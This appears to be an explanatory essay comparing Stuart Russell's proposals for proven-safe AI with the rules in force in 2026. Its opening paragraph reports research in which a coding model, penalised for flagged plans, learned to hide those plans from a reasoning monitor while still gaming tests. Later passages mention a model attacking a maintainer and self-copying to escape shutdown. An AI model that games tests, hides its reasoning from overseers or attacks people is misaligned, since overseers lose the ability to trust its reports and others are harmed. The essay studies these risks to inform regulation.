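Companies rely heavily on a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, showed how training can make that reasoning less informative. They used a second model to read the reasoning of a model learning to program and flag any plan to cheat, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. When they penalised the first model for flagged plans, it learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning but often went on cheating.

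Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the training had worked. The experiment supports Russell's view that training on outward behaviour can hide a fault instead of removing it. It equally supports the companies' view that they learn by building, since the researchers could hardly have found this effect without training a model. The researchers then advised developers against strongly penalising what models write in their reasoning. They could still detect the cheating by looking at the programs the model wrote, but it would be harder to notice if the model's actions were too complicated for people to judge.

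### Proofs for 123 libraries

Russell's side also had good news in October 2026. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years of work, which made them impractical for most software. A separate program checks each proof, so even an untrusted AI system could produce software that people have good reason to trust, which is one of the hopes behind Guaranteed Safe AI.

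The proofs have the same three parts as that proposal, and all three are unusually easy to supply here. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which test programs feed data into the libraries. The world model describes a particular type of processor running Linux. The specification is that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. Software engineers agree that crashes are bad and can define them in a few lines.

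Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company verifies software, warn in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its own model and specification. For example, a library can run without crashing and still give wrong answers. They say that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

For a neural network, the gap is much wider. Even if engineers had proved that the software running Mythos 5 never crashes, the model could still have attacked the maintainer, because the attack didn't require any error in the computation. The harm came from the output's effect on people outside the computer. Proving that the model would never launch such an attack would require a definition of an unauthorised attack, a model of who owns what on the internet, and a way to reason about a network whose billions of parameters nobody wrote.

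Researchers have proved properties of neural networks directly, but only for small networks with simple jobs. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) verified networks designed to help drones avoid collisions with other aircraft. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the team could state exactly which advice was wrong in which situation. A language model accepts any text, and nobody has been able to specify which replies would be dangerous in which circumstances.

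## What Russell asks of governments, and what the rules require

At the IASEAI question session on 29 January 2026, three weeks before his talk in New Delhi, Russell explained what he meant by strict safety requirements. A developer could release a system only after proving that it stayed within a set limit for each kind of harm. The laws that governments have passed since 2024 are less strict. They mostly require companies to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, write down their method and report what goes wrong.

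### A limit for each harm

Stellar Moments reports two of the limits Russell suggested in January. He suggested that people might tolerate a system that impersonates a human being once a month, but he kept the limit for extinction at one in 100 million per year. The impersonation limit is more than a billion times looser.

Even the loose limit of one impersonation a month is demanding, because for a service that handles a billion conversations a day, it means one in 30 billion conversations. But a developer could show that it meets this limit. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, about 90 billion conversations without an impersonation would be enough. That is three months of use, compared with 300 million years for the extinction limit. A regulator could therefore start with survivable harms that are common enough to count, and use them to learn which developers can keep risk within the limits they promise.

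### Proof before release

Russell wants AI systems to be proven safe before they are sold, rather than companies to be fined after harm occurs. ITU quotes him citing the airworthiness certificate that every aircraft needs and the clinical trials that every medicine must go through. In January he also cited buildings, which can't open until they pass inspection, and aircraft engines, which he said must run for 80,000 hours without failing. An 80,000-hour test before release isn't feasible, because it would take more than nine years. The American endurance test for a new engine lasts 150 hours. Engineers infer an engine's longer-term reliability from what they know about metals, heat and wear, and nobody has comparable knowledge of neural networks.

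AI systems also have to withstand people who deliberately look for the weakest safeguard, a problem that doesn't arise when designing buildings for earthquakes. In the 2023 Senate testimony that CHAI published, Russell described Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. His research group found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play, a weakness that an inspector would have missed by testing the programs only against champions.

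The World Economic Forum (2025) lists registration, licensing and certification as possible checks before release, and suggests that certification could require a safety case. It also reports concerns about whether companies could comply and whether regulators could enforce the rules. At a press briefing in September 2025, Russell responded to the first concern by saying that companies can comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", according to The Verge Today.

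### Red lines

A red line bans a behaviour outright. IASEAI's list includes copying itself, advising on biological weapons and impersonating people, and Russell has also proposed banning breaking into other people's computers. An inspector can recognise these behaviours without calculating the chance of extinction. Some would be early steps towards loss of control, because a system that has copied itself onto a thousand machines, for example, is much harder to switch off.

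But no test can prove that a system will never do something, so a regulator who enforces a red line still has to decide what rate of violations to accept. Russell's tolerance of one impersonation a month implies this, since impersonation is on IASEAI's list of red lines.

Russell has proposed that governments take an offending system off the market immediately and fine its developer 10 per cent of annual revenue (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). "It puts the existential risk on the company," he said.

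The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an international agreement, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The agreement might, for example, prohibit using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*). Governments had not reached one by early December 2026.

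At the AI Safety Connect Day workshop, the organizers asked speakers to identify where countries' red lines already overlap and how to turn them into global mechanisms. The speakers included a member of the European Parliament, Denmark's technology ambassador, an adviser to the Vatican, and officials from Brazil, Japan and Singapore. Two attendees who wrote about the week complained that nobody explained how to implement or enforce the red lines. They also thought the bar was far too low, since most people already agree that AI must not kill anyone.

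Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a think tank, was one of the listed speakers and had raised the problem of enforcement at the September briefing. She called for an independent global institution "with teeth" to define, monitor and enforce red lines, because companies' own policies "fall short for real enforcement". The low bar is easier to defend, because rival governments are most likely to agree to rule out things that none of them wants. The United States and China have already agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

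### Liability

At the January session Russell made his strongest case for liability, which he said economists at Berkeley consider "probably the most powerful lever". Software companies usually disclaim responsibility in their terms of use, and he cited a Microsoft licence that limits the company's liability to five dollars. If developers had to pay for the harm they cause, they would need insurance, and insurers would demand safety measures before selling it. Insurers did something similar with electricity. After early wiring caused fires and electrocutions, they set up Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies electrical products.

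A court can award damages without understanding how a model works, so liability avoids much of the difficulty of proof. But after an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages. Liability also gives a company little reason to limit the size of a disaster that it expects would bankrupt it anyway.

A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. At $10 million a life, somewhat less than American regulators use, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. The fair yearly premium for a developer that exactly meets Russell's limit would be

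$80,000,000,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 = $800 million

which a large company could afford. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, the premium would be $800 trillion, about seven times what the whole world produces in a year. No insurer could pay the claim in either case. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. This works only if there are small accidents first.

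From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive will make producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems, when it causes death, injury or damage to property. Victims will not have to show that the company was careless, but they will still generally have to show that the product was defective.

### Chips that check software

All these rules depend on the authorities being able to find the developer. Anyone can copy dangerous software for free and publish it anonymously, whereas making advanced chips takes equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of engineers. Russell therefore wants chips that run software only if it comes with a proof of safety.

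The idea resembles one in *Proof-Carrying Code*, a 1997 paper by the computer scientist George Necula. A programmer attaches a mathematical proof that the program obeys certain rules, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is quick and mechanical, like checking a completed sudoku. No central authority has to approve each program, which matters to Russell because he worries about concentrated power. He said the hardware and security experts he consulted were "reasonably optimistic".

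Russell returned to the idea in an Estonian interview. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports his concern about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can remove the safeguards and ask for help with biological weapons, and no developer can recall the copies. He suggested building a security lock into chips during production and called for a shutdown code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

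The difficulty is deciding what the proof must show, since proofs like Claude's show only that a program won't crash. A strict chip would not run any large language model. A more lenient one might accept a signature from an approved developer instead of a proof, but that would again require a central authority, to approve the developers. Chips already in use would not have the lock.

American legislators are considering a much simpler mechanism. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to verify their location to stop smugglers from taking them to China. Location checks would help the authorities find a chip, but not determine what it was running.

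### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

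That chapter comes close to Russell's idea. A company must set "risk acceptance criteria" for each systemic risk, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but may do so in words instead of numbers. The company chooses the criteria and applies them itself. It normally has to send its report to the European AI Office by the time it releases the model, but doesn't have to wait for an answer.

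California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so Russell's fine of 10 per cent of revenue would be at least 50 times as large.

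New York's RAISE Act started out closer to what Russell wants. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law into line with California's. From 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

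The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord concerns AI in general; the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so it is hard to say yet what the auditors will check.

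Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than Russell. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent systems and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar's priority for the next Congress is now a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

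| | Binding? | Acts before release? | States a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's proposal | Yes | Yes, no release without proof | Yes, one for each harm |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is, the Code is voluntary | Yes, but the company judges its own model | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Only by requiring disclosure | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Only by requiring disclosure | No |
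| White House Accord | No | Audits and internal controls, no approval | No, standards still to come |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Only if Congress passes it | Yes, by banning development | No, it lists forbidden traits |

### Why companies use capability thresholds

The laws in California and New York require company frameworks, and the European Code builds on them. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which specify what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for instance, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it.

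Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared this approach with Russell's in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold directly states how much risk is too much, for example by capping how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of a certain amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because the risk is what people care about, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

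To take an invented example, suppose a regulator tolerates a one in 1,000 chance per year that somebody uses a model to carry out a deadly biological attack. If 20 people a year would try, each may have at most about a one in 20,000 chance of succeeding with the model's help. The company then looks for the test results that would indicate a chance that high and sets its capability threshold safely below them. If 200 people would try, the permitted chance falls to one in 200,000, and the threshold has to be lower.

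A company that starts with the capability threshold never has to state these numbers. Even if its tests are careful and its safeguards good, an outsider can't tell whether it accepts a risk of one in 1,000 or one in ten. The company can also change the threshold. A limit would matter most if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in that case.

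Even the invented calculation can't be done for loss of control, because nobody knows how to convert a test score into a probability that people lose control. Koessler and her co-authors would rely on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve, whereas Russell would not allow the release. They agree with him that governments should decide, since they regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

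### Innovation

The most common objection to rules like Russell's is that they slow down useful technology. In 2023 he complained that governments had heard this for decades and that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems". In January he answered the objection with the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. By his account, Boeing bypassed certification to get the plane to market quickly, and two crashes killed 346 people. He put the total cost at about $80 billion and said the United States lost its lead in commercial aviation to Airbus "because of deregulation".

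The crashes cost Boeing far more than careful certification would have, but "bypassed" is too strong because the plane was certified. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and Boeing staff misled the agency about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. Approval before release therefore fails if the regulator depends on the company for information. European regulators already depend on AI developers in this way.

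In New Delhi, Russell recalled an AI chief executive telling him that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case because it would get governments to regulate, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* explains that in the executive's other case, governments never step in. Chernobyl also supports Russell's point about innovation, since Italians voted against nuclear power the following year and the country closed its plants. Opponents of regulation, however, blame tighter safety rules for much of the rise in the cost of American reactors since the 1970s.

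Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, thinks this hardly matters because the two kinds of mistake are so unequal. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she calls the stakes of too much regulation "minuscule" compared with those of too little, and doubts that a society that stopped AI would take very long to restart it. Someone who expects AI to prevent many of the 170,000 deaths a day would not call the harm from delay minuscule. Her argument about reversibility is stronger, because a legislature can repeal a bad law.

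### China and other rivals

Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's intelligence service MI6, raised a geopolitical version of the objection at the 2023 festival where Russell proposed his fines. He warned that if regulation makes innovation too difficult, "we will become dependent on China for our basic goods and services".

Russell replies that China has "maybe the strictest AI regulation in the world". He has a point about approval before release, because Chinese companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. The technical standard for these assessments requires at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. But much of the standard concerns political and social content, and a pass mark of 90 per cent is far less strict than one in 100 million.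 Strict censorship of chatbots doesn't show that China would hold back a powerful system because it might escape control.

Some AI experts in China are also interested in limits, though they do not speak for the government. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University called for more research to define red lines, and that Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, proposed an international effort to define them.

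*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the American AI executives Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for slower development in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Their proposals depend on cooperation between companies and, to some extent, on government regulation, but President Trump has pushed back. Russell interprets such statements from companies as a signal to governments to broker or impose an agreement.

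How much a pause would hurt the United States depends on its lead over China. Transformer reports that OpenAI plans to run its automated AI researcher on about eight times as much effective computing power as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has in total. With that lead, American companies could probably spend months on safety work and still be ahead. But the article argues that a temporary lead could become permanent if AI starts to improve itself, which gives each side a reason to hurry. Russell's limit is therefore much easier to defend as an international agreement than as a rule for one country, but the US government has so far opposed formal global governance of AI.

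### Whether regulators could judge

Roeland Decorte, who runs a health technology start-up, told Taylor that regulators would never know enough to tell what a particular algorithm contains. At the same festival, the NATO official David van Weel, who wanted regulation quickly, warned that rules based on today's AI would be obsolete within two years.

Russell's scheme partly avoids both problems. The developer has to produce the proof, so the regulator only has to judge it, and a limit on the probability of extinction applies to any kind of AI. The existing laws will become outdated faster because they use computation thresholds, which become less meaningful as developers learn to get more from less computation. The European Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶.

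Judging a proof still takes expertise, as the Boeing case showed. A government can hire people who can test the most advanced models. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, reconstructed the Mythos 5 attack in detail. They could report how often the model attacked in a simulation, but not the probability that it would cause a catastrophe. A regulator with the best available staff could enforce red lines and capability thresholds today, but if it applied Russell's limit for extinction risk, it would have to reject every application.

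### Whether the New Delhi summit neglected safety

Governments had a chance to discuss such limits at the India AI Impact Summit. In its *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked participating countries to demand safety guarantees from developers in proportion to the risk. It suggested that emerging economies use their combined market power, including India's 900 million consumers, to insist on tests for catastrophic risk before release.

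The summit produced nothing that strong. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports complaints that the summit avoided firm accountability measures and made little use of grassroots groups' proposals for transparency obligations and independent oversight. Brookings (2026) took the United States' endorsement of the summit's declaration as a sign that Washington might support cooperation as long as it stayed voluntary.

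Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, rejects the charge that India sidelined safety. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre, he estimates that more than 60 per cent of the events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration" and related matters. His group produced a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed, and a plan for a shared collection of safety tests and benchmarks suited to poorer countries. Leading AI companies also promised to publish data on how people use their systems. Another defender interviewed by Carnegie, who has attended all four summits in the series, argues that the attention to crop yields, jobs and public services was a necessary part of the safety agenda and did not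 dilute it.

Ravindran can't answer the critics with his 60 per cent figure, because a session on access to AI in rural clinics would count towards it. By his own account, the guidance note deliberately prescribes nothing, the shared collection got too little money to develop its own tests, and the company commitments were "lightweight", and two companies declined to sign them. But a test that works in Hindi or Swahili is a real safety measure for people whose languages the developers have neglected. Few of the governments present could have stopped an American company from releasing anything.

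His main argument is that countries that could use AI to bring basic health care and education to hundreds of millions of people should not have to begin the conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". He meant the figure as an example of a risk too small to lead with, and gave no time period. A one-in-a-million risk spread over a century equals Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year, but an annual risk of that size would be 100 times the limit.
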